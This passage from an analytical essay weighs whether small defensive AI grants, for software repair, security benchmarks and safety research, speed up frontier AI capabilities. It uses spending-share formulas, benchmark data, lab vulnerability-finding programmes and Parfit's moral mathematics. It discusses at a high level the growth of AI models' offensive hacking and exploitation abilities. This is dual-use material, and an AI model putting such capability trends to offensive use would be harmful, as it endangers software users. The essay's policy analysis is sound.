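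Secrecy also makes it harder for a project to judge its own effect. EleutherAI knew that OpenAI had a better model than GPT-J, because OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper and was selling access to it. But a team with a new way of training models to repair code can't easily find out whether the labs already use the same method or have never thought of it. Asking a lab may give the idea away.

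## Small projects that change what frontier labs work on

A project can affect AI capabilities even if the labs use nothing it made. Suppose the foundation's flaw-repair tool works so well that a frontier lab assigns its own team to the problem. The lab may ignore the tool's code and train its next model to repair software in a different way. Its spending on that team would still result partly from the grant, but premise 4 doesn't count that spending.

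### How a small project can move a large budget

A demonstration can change what a lab spends money on by showing that something is possible. Say a lab thinks a model that repairs software well would be worth $200 million to it, and that trying to build one would cost $50 million. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 25%. If the lab's researchers put the chance at 10%, they will work on something else. A $2 million project with a working prototype might raise their estimate to 40%, and the lab would then spend the $50 million.

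A benchmark gives developers a score to improve. Forethought argues that metrics speed up development mainly because they allow rapid, automated learning. A system can make a huge number of attempts and learn from the results without a person checking each one, as Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. This makes researchers already working on a task more productive. A lab that publishes its score beside its rivals' also has a reason to raise it, and may bring in researchers from other work to do so.

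A project can also reveal a market or a public need. If 500 companies ask to buy the foundation's tool, the labs learn that customers will pay for software repair. If the project finds serious flaws in software that hospitals use, officials and journalists may press the labs to help.

### What the moved money does to capability

Suppose a $2 million project leads the labs to redirect 0.1% of their $50 billion research budget. That is $50 million, or 25 times the project's cost. Such a shift could involve only about ten researchers, since Anthropic spends about $5 million a year per employee on research computing.

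The labs would have spent the $50 million on something anyway, so the effect on capability depends on what they gave up. Let M be the money they move in a year and R their total research spending. Let a(old) and a(new) be the capability per dollar of the old and new uses, on a scale where the labs' average research dollar is 1. Then

speed-up ≈ λ × (M/R) × (a(new) − a(old)) × 1 year

The result can be positive, zero or negative. The yields in this table are illustrative, with λ at 1.

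| Where the $50 million comes from | Where it goes | Yield before and after | Effect on general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average research | Coding research that also helps the labs' own engineers | 1 → 1.5 | 4.4 hours earlier |
| Average research | Equally productive research | 1 → 1 | None |
| Average research | Defensive work with few other uses | 1 → 0.2 | 7 hours later |
| Marketing | Average research | 0 → 1 | 8.8 hours earlier |

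At average productivity, the project's own $2 million would bring capabilities forward by 21 minutes. Redirecting the $50 million has the same effect if the new use is more productive than the old one by only 4% of the labs' average. This effect is still modest, because even if the difference were 50% of the average, the project would have to redirect about $274 million to bring general capability forward by a day.

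Most small projects don't change any lab's plans, so a funder also has to multiply the lab spending a project could redirect by the chance that it will. If a project has a 1 in 25 chance of redirecting $50 million, the expected amount redirected is $2 million, the same as the project's cost. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected amount is $50,000.

The formula needs different yields for offensive capability, because a dollar spent on finding software flaws may improve a model's ability to break into computers far more than an average research dollar does. The same redirection could therefore delay general progress by a few hours but bring a particular hacking skill forward by weeks. This is more likely if such skills come from deliberate training than if they follow from better general models.

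### SWE-bench and the race in coding

SWE-bench is an academic benchmark that became a headline measure at the frontier labs. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the code from before a programmer fixed the problem and has to write its own fix. The fix must pass hidden tests that the old code failed, without breaking anything that worked before. When SWE-bench came out in October 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the problems.

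In August 2024, OpenAI published a cleaned-up version called SWE-bench Verified. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), this version became a standard metric in announcements of frontier models. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison called SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that labs "love to list in their model releases". By then the best score on the Verified version was 80.9%, though Claude 2 had attempted a different set of problems.

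OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Some tests rejected correct fixes for not using a function name that the problem description never mentioned. A model that solved every fair problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so the best models had little room left for real improvement. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

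The labs clearly followed SWE-bench, but that doesn't prove they shifted spending because of it, since a lab that already wanted a better programming model would also have published its score. The direct evidence of spending is OpenAI's work on the benchmark itself, which took about 5,100 reviews for the Verified version and at least 828 more for the audit. Even at $200 a review, OpenAI would have spent about $1.2 million on measuring models rather than improving them.

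The recited fixes don't prove that labs trained for the test. OpenAI attributes them to the use of public code, which is where the SWE-bench problems come from and which many developers train on anyway. A model could have memorised the fixes even if nobody at the lab cared about its score.

One way to look for redirection is to check whether models improved more on the skills a benchmark tests than on closely related skills it leaves out. SWE-bench Verified covers only Python, so if labs aimed at it, their models should have improved more in Python than in other languages. SWE-bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI recommends, covers four languages, but its problems are also harder and less likely to have appeared in training. Its lower top score (56.8% in February 2026) therefore doesn't show that labs neglected other languages. The labs' internal budgets, or their orders for training tasks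 in the SWE-bench format, would be much better evidence.

The labs had strong reasons to work on coding even if no benchmark had existed. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI as in a "race to build the most powerful coding model", and programmers are paying customers. SWE-bench therefore probably did more to change how the labs measured progress than to persuade them to work on programming. It could still have led them to work on certain coding skills first, such as fixing problems in large existing programs.

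Even a small shift towards coding could matter, because better programming models help labs do research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes how the company used early versions of that model to debug the model's training and analyse test results. At first, money that SWE-bench moved into coding may therefore have advanced AI capabilities more than average lab spending did. The benefit would have fallen once the remaining problems were mostly faulty or memorised. A lab that worked to raise its score from 75% to 81% could have spent much of that effort on gains with no practical use.

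### What the labs say about training for cyber defence

Frontier labs have said more about why they train models in defensive security. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) explains that Claude's hacking skills had been by-products of building a generally useful assistant. While preparing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic assigned a small research team to make the model better at finding flaws, patching them and testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as writing malware or training the model in advanced exploitation (turning a known flaw into a working attack). Sonnet 4.5 found flaws in code as well as or better than Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released two months earlier.

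Anthropic cites DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, an outside defensive project, among its reasons for thinking that AI had reached a turning point in security. It also cites other labs' success in finding new flaws, a criminal's use of Claude to run a large data-extortion scheme, and increasingly complex espionage operations. Anthropic doesn't say that it would have acted later without the contest. If the extortion and espionage cases would have been enough to persuade it, the contest didn't change what it worked on.

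The timing also makes it hard to give the contest much credit. Anthropic published its account about two months after the final, and by then it had already trained and released the model. The team may well have started the work before anyone knew the results. Anthropic had also donated credits to the competitors, so it was already interested in the problem. The semifinal a year earlier could have influenced the work, but Anthropic doesn't mention it.

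Outside projects played a clearer role in measuring the work. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench, a set of problems from contests in which players break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". With ten attempts at each problem, the model solved 76.5%, compared with 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released in February 2025. Anthropic also used CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software and find new ones. Anthropic says external tests help ensure that it isn't just teaching its models to pass its own tests. A small project can influence a lab this way even if it didn't prompt the work, because researchers with a reliable score can tell sooner which of their ideas help.

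OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. It presented this as part of an effort to help defenders find and fix flaws faster while slowing misuse, and named no outside project as the reason. OpenAI says in the introduction to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) that it is treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity as a precaution and wants to make the same capabilities as easily available to defenders as possible.

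OpenAI has since announced a version of GPT-5.4 for verified defenders, trained to be "cyber-permissive", in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*. In June 2026 it released an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber for finding flaws and helping to patch them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws* (2026). Some of this training may add little skill, since a model can become more useful to defenders just by refusing fewer requests.

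These public explanations are weak evidence either way. Companies rarely list everything that influenced a research decision, and they have an obvious reason to present security training as a response to danger instead of an attempt to sell a product. But nothing in the explanations shows that a small defensive project led either lab to redirect a large amount of money.

### Deliberate focus or general progress

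OpenAI's models got much better at hacking before the company trained any of them directly to find flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on its capture-the-flag test rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), published a week later, reports another jump and says that general advances in the company's models also led to jumps in specialised fields such as cybersecurity.

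The direct training that followed doesn't stand out in the results. These are the scores OpenAI published for GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessor:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag (hacking) | 67.4% | 77.6% | +10.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing software) | 56.4% | 56.8% | +0.4 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | 76.0% | 81.4% | +5.4 |
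| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 64.0% | 77.3% | +13.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 38.2% | 64.7% | +26.5 |

The first two rows show a rise in hacking and almost no change in general programming, but the model improved even more on command-line tasks and on using a desktop computer. Much of hacking consists of running commands and working through many steps, so general gains in those skills could explain the whole rise.

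The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has a longer record, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. For example, it estimates that Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with a fixed limit on how much text the model can process. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. AISI compares this with results from METR, a research non-profit that takes similar measurements for software engineering. METR's results imply a doubling every 4.2 months over a similar period.

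| Kind of task | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, AISI estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Hacking, AISI estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Software engineering, from METR's results | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

AI models' hacking ability improved at about the same rate as their programming ability in general, or slightly more slowly. AISI found that leaving out any one model gave a doubling time for hacking between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the difference from programming's 4.2 months isn't meaningful. Hacking would probably have improved faster than programming if the labs had moved a lot of effort into security and that effort had been the main source of progress.

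The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of deliberate training, because hacking might have fallen behind programming without it. AISI's estimate of the doubling time dropped from 8 months to 4.7 in the months after Anthropic's focused work on Sonnet 4.5, which is consistent with such an effect. But each estimate depends on only a few models, and only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

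Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well above the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses an index of about fifteen security benchmarks to estimate that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

Yet Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities, and attributes them to general improvements in skills such as coding and reasoning. In its tests on about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten separate, fully patched targets, while the earlier Opus 4.6 took full control of none. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploitation, one of the skills that Anthropic's defensive team had deliberately avoided when training Sonnet 4.5.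 The claim about Mythos Preview's training is Anthropic's own, and the model may still have benefited from earlier training in finding flaws.

The labs' hacking ability so far therefore seems to come mainly from general progress, and less from deliberate training. A small project that persuaded a lab to assign ten people to finding flaws would probably have brought this ability forward by less than one would expect from the lab's security budget alone.

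Labs can also shift spending from training models to using them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave organisations up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws with Mythos Preview. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI thinks this may partly reflect sharply higher spending on the search, since earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found only one new flaw, of low severity, in curl, a heavily audited program that several AI scanners had already checked. A project that persuades a lab to donate computing for finding flaws could help defenders a lot without making any model more capable.

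### When changing the labs' priorities is the aim

Some advocates of defensive AI recommend projects partly for their potential to influence larger organisations. Forethought suggests creating benchmarks for skills that would make the world safer, such as negotiation, because developers may adopt these benchmarks as targets. It thinks a prize for better benchmarks might sometimes achieve more than collecting data directly. It also suggests building early versions of a useful application to encourage further investment, and persuading AI companies to devote more of their computing power to defensive uses.

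Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make a similar case for demonstrations. Market forces may overwhelm whatever a small project builds, but the project can use those forces by showing that an application is valuable. For example, the foundation could show that hospitals would pay for automatic software repair, and companies with far more money might then develop it further.

A funder may reasonably hope for this, but then cannot also use premise 4 to dismiss the risk. If the expected benefit includes $50 million of work by frontier labs, the expected side effects must include that work's effect on general and offensive capability. These side effects may well be small or even favourable, since moving money from average research into narrow defensive work slows general progress slightly. But the funder has to estimate them from the labs' spending, because the 21-minute estimate covers only the project's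 own $2 million.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also discuss attempts to steer the field towards safer ways of building AI, such as favouring agents that people assemble from language models and other software. The steps these agents take are easier to inspect than those of an agent trained as a single system. Impressive early results can attract enough researchers for the preferred approach to keep developing without further support. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that steering the field in this way could affect overall AI progress more than work on a specific application does. A successful $2 million project would influence a design that labs use for many purposes, so it could affect general capability far more than a security benchmark would.

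### Whether the labs would have followed revenue anyway

The usual reply is that labs go where they can make money, and would soon have turned to coding and security on their own. A good deal of evidence supports this. OpenAI released three coding models between November 2025 and February 2026. It now has a security product line, Codex Security, and Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* promotes a rival product, Claude Security. OpenAI announced that it had directly trained a model to find flaws four months after Anthropic announced its defensive training. If a small project had persuaded Anthropic to start, OpenAI might have started at almost the same time without that project, though it may also have been responding to Anthropic.

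Forethought partly agrees. It thinks outsiders may be able to bring the most obviously profitable applications forward by only a few weeks or months. In the example of the $2 million project, suppose the labs would have moved the same $50 million a year into the area three months later anyway. The project then redirects only $12.5 million of spending. If the extra progress from moving each dollar is half the labs' average progress per dollar, the project brings general capability forward by about 1.1 hours instead of 4.4.

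That is still about three times the 21 minutes from the project's own budget. At $50 million a year, the labs redirect $2 million in about 15 days, so a lead of a few weeks can be enough for the redirected money to exceed the grant. The reply shows that the redirection is temporary, which reduces its effect but doesn't make premise 4 true.

Labs also can't pursue revenue until they know it exists. As Habryka argued about RLHF, companies with large budgets may neglect a valuable opportunity for years. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that the market might take a year or two to adjust to an outside investment in an application. A project that finds the first paying customers could bring commercial work forward by that long, and would then be partly responsible for the labs' later revenue.

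The reply is weakest for work that few customers will pay for, such as tools for verifying treaties or some kinds of pathogen screening. Forethought thinks outsiders might bring applications with weak commercial incentives forward by many months or even years, so a small project could influence a lab for longest in these areas. Much of this work is specialised and would probably add less to general capability than the research it replaced. But if it involves dangerous knowledge, such as which changes make a virus harder to detect, redirecting a lab towards it could advance an offensive capability for years before anyone else had a commercial reason to work on it.

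## Whether a project too small to advance capabilities is too small to help defence

According to the argument from small budgets, the foundation's $1 million is too little to affect what AI can do. The *consistency objection* is that it would then also be too little to make anyone safer, since the same people do the same work with the same money. A funder who estimates the harm by dividing the grant by the labs' $50 billion, but estimates the benefit by picturing well-protected hospitals, seems to be using two standards.

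A small effect can still be worth having, which partly answers the objection. The launch announcement for Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year. The foundation's grant would repay its cost by preventing one part in 500,000 of that, too little to notice in the total. But a tiny addition to a very large harm can matter too. A funder who dismisses 10 minutes of AI progress but still counts on useful protection therefore needs a reason to think that the money has more effect on defence than on capabilities.

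### Neglected fields

The usual reason is neglectedness, meaning that a grant makes more difference where few others are spending. Suppose a defensive field spends $50 million a year. The foundation's $1 million adds 2%, which puts the field about a week ahead by the spending-share formula with λ at 1. The same money puts the frontier 10 minutes ahead, because the labs spend 1,000 times as much as the field.

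Some defensive funders are smaller than that. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for security work on open-source software, gave out just over $7 million in 2025. Its *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* reports that more than $3.5 million of this paid for security engineers at large open-source foundations, $1.75 million went to the registries where programmers download shared code, and $1.25 million bought over 60 security audits. At about $21,000 an audit, the foundation's grant would pay for nearly 50 more, or cover Alpha-Omega's whole budget for 52 days.

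AI safety research has more money. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the grantmaker Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure, and the totals on its website suggest about $350 million for 2026. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million. If all of this goes to AI safety, $1 million would cover about 18 hours of the three funders' combined giving. Its effect would still be about 100 times what it is at the frontier. Biosecurity gets much less from at least one of these funders. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts its share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million at 7%, or about $2.4 million.

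A funder can abuse these comparisons by defining the field so narrowly that any grant looks important. Other organisations besides Alpha-Omega pay to secure open-source software, and many large companies employ engineers to do it. The fair comparison is with everything that would otherwise do the same job, including commercial products. A week of progress is also worth little in a field that achieves little in a year, and other funders may have neglected it for that reason.

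The neglectedness argument, that a small project adds little when frontier labs already spend billions, applies only to general capabilities. If few others are looking for flaws in a certain kind of hospital equipment, a grant to look for them may bring forward both the repairs and the break-ins by a week.

### Where a defence gets its improvements

The week's lead also assumes that the field improves through its own work. Many defensive tools run on frontier models and get better whenever the models do. Suppose a share s of a tool's improvement comes from the field's own work and the rest comes from better models. Then $1 million brings the tool forward by

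speed-up ≈ s × 7.3 days + (1 − s) × 10 minutes

| Share of improvement from the field's own work | What $1 million does for the defence |
|---|---|
| All | 7.3 days |
| Half | 3.7 days |
| One-tenth | 18 hours |
| One-hundredth | 2 hours |
| None | 10 minutes |

Even if the field contributes only a hundredth of the improvement, the grant speeds up the defence about 11 times as much as it speeds up the frontier. The consistency objection holds fully only in the last row, where the grant is an equally tiny share of both.

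In the formula, the two sources of improvement are interchangeable, but in practice they often aren't. A system for screening DNA orders might need both a model that recognises dangerous sequences and a connection to DNA manufacturers' ordering software, and it can't start work until both are ready. Finishing the connection a week sooner gives an extra week of protection if the model is already finished by then, but no extra protection if the system would still be waiting for the model.

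The grant therefore helps most where the models are good enough and something else is holding the defence back. Forethought suggests that the obstacle might be an awkward interface, a lack of trust in the supplier, institutions that aren't ready to adopt the tool, or missing privacy technology. A lack of specialist data can also be an obstacle. A hospital won't change its procedures just because a frontier lab releases a new model.

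Finding software flaws now seems to belong near the bottom of the table. In a May update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but a small team improving search methods would struggle to match a tenfold gain.

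Checking and repairing the flaws still takes a lot of human work. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, most without outside review, and knew of 629 that the maintainers had patched. It says human review is the step that limits the pace.

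Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, relayed figures showing that by late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. The patched share has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled to about 4,500. Some of those reports are recent, and Anthropic thinks it misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced. Even so, several maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need more time to write patches.

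A new tool that only finds more flaws could leave these maintainers worse off. The foundation's tool would be more useful if it produced patches that maintainers could easily accept, or if some of the $1 million paid people to check reports first. Businesses that used Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

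Researchers disagree about how far AI safety work depends on better models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* describes a "capability-enabled" hypothesis, under which researchers usually can't discover a problem or develop a fix until models are capable enough. Under the "capability-independent" hypothesis, they can keep making significant advances with weaker models. In that case, a safety grant buys its full share of the field's progress. If the capability-enabled hypothesis is right, a grant may come too early to help, as Christiano found when he hoped to study debate with models of GPT-3's generation. But once a suitable model exists, somebody still has to do the safety research, and a $1 million grant can pay for a good part of one line of research even if the model cost $1 billion.

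### How long a defensive head start lasts

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt favour speeding up protective applications, but they give several reasons why the gains may not last. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a funder pays for work that customers would have paid for, companies may do less of it, and progress then returns to its earlier path unless the funding continues. Automation can also let anyone repeat the work later for almost nothing. They call these "swamping" effects.

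A project can also become irrelevant, either because it doesn't work with newer AI systems or because those systems make it unnecessary. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give the example of older translation software, which deep learning made obsolete.

AI has already made some security engineering work much faster. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how engineers at Trail of Bits used GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to build a fuzzing lab, a collection of tests that feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. This took less than a day, and the company estimates that it would take at least several weeks by hand. If the foundation had paid a team to build such a lab by hand in 2025, its lead would have lasted until engineers could get a model like this one.

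The repairs would outlast the lab, though. A flaw the team patched in 2025 stays patched after a better tool replaces the one that found it. The repair prevents whatever harm attackers would have done with the flaw before somebody else fixed it. The foundation therefore has reason to judge its flaw-repair tool by the repairs it produces in its first year or two, rather than by whether anyone still uses it after five.

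Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing projects that pay off soon, or work that is slow to automate because it needs human input or biological experiments. They also prefer collecting good datasets to improving software built around one model, since datasets are more likely to stay useful. But data that helps defenders through several generations of models may help the labs' general training for just as long.

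Their main reply is that even a short lead can be valuable at a crucial time. For example, OpenAI found a flaw in the Firefox browser while testing GPT‑5.5 for safety, and Mozilla released a patch two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which security researchers win prizes for breaking into up-to-date software. Five of the six teams that had entered to attack Firefox withdrew, and nobody broke into it at the contest. OpenAI says the patch prompted the withdrawals, which suggests that several teams had found the same flaw independently. But two days was enough only because the contest had a fixed date, and attackers don't usually announce when they will attack.

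Suppose a protection would otherwise be ready in two years, and the threat it guards against is equally likely to appear at any time in the next five. Having the protection a week earlier then gives about a 1-in-250 chance that it will be in place before a threat that would otherwise have come first. Spending $1 million to gain that week is justified if the protection would prevent more than $250 million of damage in the few days between the threat appearing and the date the protection would otherwise have been ready. A new pandemic virus might do that much damage, but most software flaws wouldn't. If the threat already exists, as with ordinary cybercrime, each day the protection arrives earlier prevents a day's damage.

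The foundation's speed also matters. The best open-weight models have recently trailed frontier models in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months. If the foundation takes six months to choose a team and the team takes another six to build the tool, attackers may have downloaded a model comparable to today's frontier models before the tool makes its first repair.

### What the labs' own programmes leave for small funders

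OpenAI's cybersecurity grants began on the same scale as the foundation's. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, which reproduces the company's notice, describes a $1 million initiative that OpenAI changed in February 2026 into a commitment of $10 million in credits for its models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed in April with up to $100 million in credits. It started with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that the project would add about 150 organisations.

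In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidised access to the company's security models and products, which OpenAI wants defenders to use within six months. Water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers in the United States have priority. At that rate, the programme would provide $1 million of access about every four and a half hours. OpenAI sets the price of its own products, so the programme may cost it much less than $1 billion. But a foundation buying model access for water companies would now add almost nothing to what OpenAI offers.

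The labs have overtaken small funders in supplying models and finding flaws, but they still rely on specialists for much of the checking and repair. Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest, committed its entire security research staff to the first stage of Patch the Planet. Its engineers reviewed every security finding by hand before sending it to a maintainer, because the models produce many false alarms. They also wrote and tested patches.

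OpenAI's *Daybreak* now reports 1,885 findings in 65 open-source projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. OpenAI earlier counted 858 findings and 143 accepted patches. The accepted patches equal about 24% of the findings, roughly twice the share of Anthropic's reported flaws that maintainers are known to have patched. The two companies count differently and work with different projects, so this is only weak evidence that sending a finished patch with the report helps.

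Labs also give money to small defensive funders. In March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and four others gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and its sister organisation, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) (Linux Foundation, 2026). Anthropic gave the two another $2.5 million in April. The gifts total about twice what Alpha-Omega spent in 2025, so even the repair work is less neglected than it was.

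There is still room for a $1 million grant. Alpha-Omega wants at least 10,000 critical projects to use advanced AI security tools before attackers can easily get the same abilities. If it spent the whole $12.5 million on that goal, each project would get $1,250. Money may not be the only shortage, though. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, said in the same announcement that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem AI tools are causing for open-source security teams. He wants maintainers to get active help with the flood of reports.

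The labs' spending can make a small grant more valuable if the grant funds work that builds on theirs. Anthropic has already paid for the search that produced about 4,500 reported but apparently unpatched flaws, so a team that helped maintainers deal with them would benefit from that search without paying for it. The foundation could also fund work on software that no lab has chosen to examine, in countries that the programmes haven't reached, or on getting users to install patches, since Anthropic's figures don't measure installation. In AI safety, it could fund independent tests of the labs' models, since a lab has a conflict of interest in judging whether its own product is safe.

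Some defensive projects add very little to offensive capability. Helping a small water company install its updates doesn't teach anyone to break in. Writing patches carries more risk, because attackers can study a published patch to learn what it fixed and then look for systems that don't have it yet. A foundation that pays for patches therefore has a reason to pay for installing them too.

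## When a small capability contribution is acceptable

Premise 5 is that a funder may disregard an effect on AI capabilities as small as 10 minutes. People who disagree about this often apply different standards. Under the *share standard*, a grant is acceptable if it adds only a negligible fraction to capability progress. Under the *ratio standard*, a grant is acceptable if its defensive benefit is large enough to justify the capability progress it causes. Under the *minimal-externalities rule*, a grant is acceptable only if it adds as little as possible to general capability, and preferably nothing.

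Only the ratio standard takes account of what a grant achieves. A project that accomplished nothing could pass both of the other tests.

### Why a tiny share can still matter

The argument from small budgets relies on the share standard, which fails when a funder applies it to many grants separately, because the funder can divide any sum into grants small enough to pass. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment could fund 25,000 grants of $1 million, and a foundation that compared each grant separately with the labs' spending would approve them all.

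The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against this kind of reasoning in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. One of the five "mistakes in moral mathematics" he listed is ignoring very small effects on very large numbers of people. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. After the last press, the victims are in severe pain. On average, each press adds a thousandth of that pain to each victim, so each torturer causes as much pain in total as if he had fully tortured one person.

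Parfit later gave the example of people who think it is better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of people an extra minute. A year is about half a million minutes. If a community of just over a million people faced this choice once for each member, choosing the year every time would give everyone one extra year, while choosing the minutes every time would give everyone two.

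Ten minutes of AI progress also affects a very large number of people, so a funder can't call the effect negligible without estimating its size. Suppose, purely for illustration, that delaying advanced AI by a year would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. Bringing it forward by 10 minutes would then raise the chance by about 1 in 5 million, or about 1,500 expected deaths among 8 billion people. Someone who thinks delay is a thousand times less valuable would estimate one or two deaths. Someone who expects faster progress to save lives on balance, perhaps through better medicine, would count the 10 minutes as a benefit.

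Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, accepts Parfit's conclusion but finds his examples unrealistic. In real cases, people often don't know which other acts have occurred or which of them caused the harm, and those responsible can use this uncertainty as an excuse. About 400,000 US servicemen were exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962, and thousands of them or their survivors blamed it for injuries and deaths. Courts had awarded benefits to only ten, because it was hard to prove that a man had received enough separate exposures to harm him. In a case about the drug DES, where nobody could trace each victim's injury to a particular manufacturer, a Michigan court made every manufacturer liable according to its share of the state's market, so even a company with a small share was responsible for a small part of the damages.

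Shrader-Frechette would ask how much each act increases the risk. Parfit moved towards a similar view. His book had said that people should sometimes judge an act by what a whole group does together, but he withdrew that claim in a draft paper, *What We Together Do* (1988). He recommended choosing the act with the greatest expected goodness, calculated by multiplying each possible effect by its probability and adding the results. In one of his examples, an act has a 50% chance of saving 20 lives and a 20% chance of costing 5, so its expected value is 10 − 1, or 9 lives. A funder can apply this method to its own grant without deciding how much blame it shares for AI progress as a whole.

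### Weighing the benefit against the cost

Adding up many grants increases their benefits as well as their harms. A hundred grants might bring AI forward by about 17 hours in total, but if each also brings a different defence forward by a week, the world gets 100 defences a week sooner. The ratio of benefit to harm is the same for all hundred grants as for one, so aggregation is a problem for the share standard but not for the ratio standard.

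The grants do have to be reasonably independent. If 100 teams build similar tools for finding flaws, the last team will mostly find flaws that others have already reported, but its published code may still help attackers. The funder should then compare how much the hundredth grant would help defenders with how much it would help attackers.

The word "ratio" is also slightly misleading. If a funder divided safety progress by acceleration, any project that caused no acceleration would have an infinite ratio and beat every other project, however little it achieved. Christiano suggests subtracting instead, so that a project's value is its safety progress minus X times the acceleration it causes, where X is how much safety progress would make up for one unit of acceleration. He thinks a project with ten units of safety progress and one of acceleration is better than one with one unit of safety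 progress and no acceleration. His formula values them at 10 − X and 1, so the first is better if X is less than 9.

In an online discussion of one grant, two participants disagreed about whether a small speed-up in AI was worth accepting for more safety work. One thought that making the AI race 0.001% faster (about 5 minutes over a year) in return for making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) was an amazingly good trade. The other thought the real acceleration was much larger. His instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up (about 9 hours over a year) would do more harm than the extra focus would do good, but he was so unsure that a decent argument could have changed his mind.

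The foundation might not need a precise value. If its $1 million grant brings a neglected defence forward by a week and the frontier forward by 10 minutes, the grant is worthwhile unless a day of frontier progress does more than about 1,000 times as much harm as a day of progress on that defence does good.

Even this test can be demanding for a pessimist, though. If a year's delay lowers catastrophic risk by one percentage point, a grant that speeds up AI by 10 minutes has to save about 1,500 lives in expectation. Work on preventing pandemics might do that, but fixing software at small utilities probably wouldn't. A pessimist could still support the software work if it sped AI up by far less than 10 minutes, which is likely when a project only deploys existing models. If it sped AI up by half a minute, it would have to save about 75 lives. Because both projects have the same budget, the pessimist's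 decision depends mainly on the content of the work.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt of Forethought also apply the ratio standard when they compare the benefits of building an application with those of longer timelines.

### The case for minimal externalities

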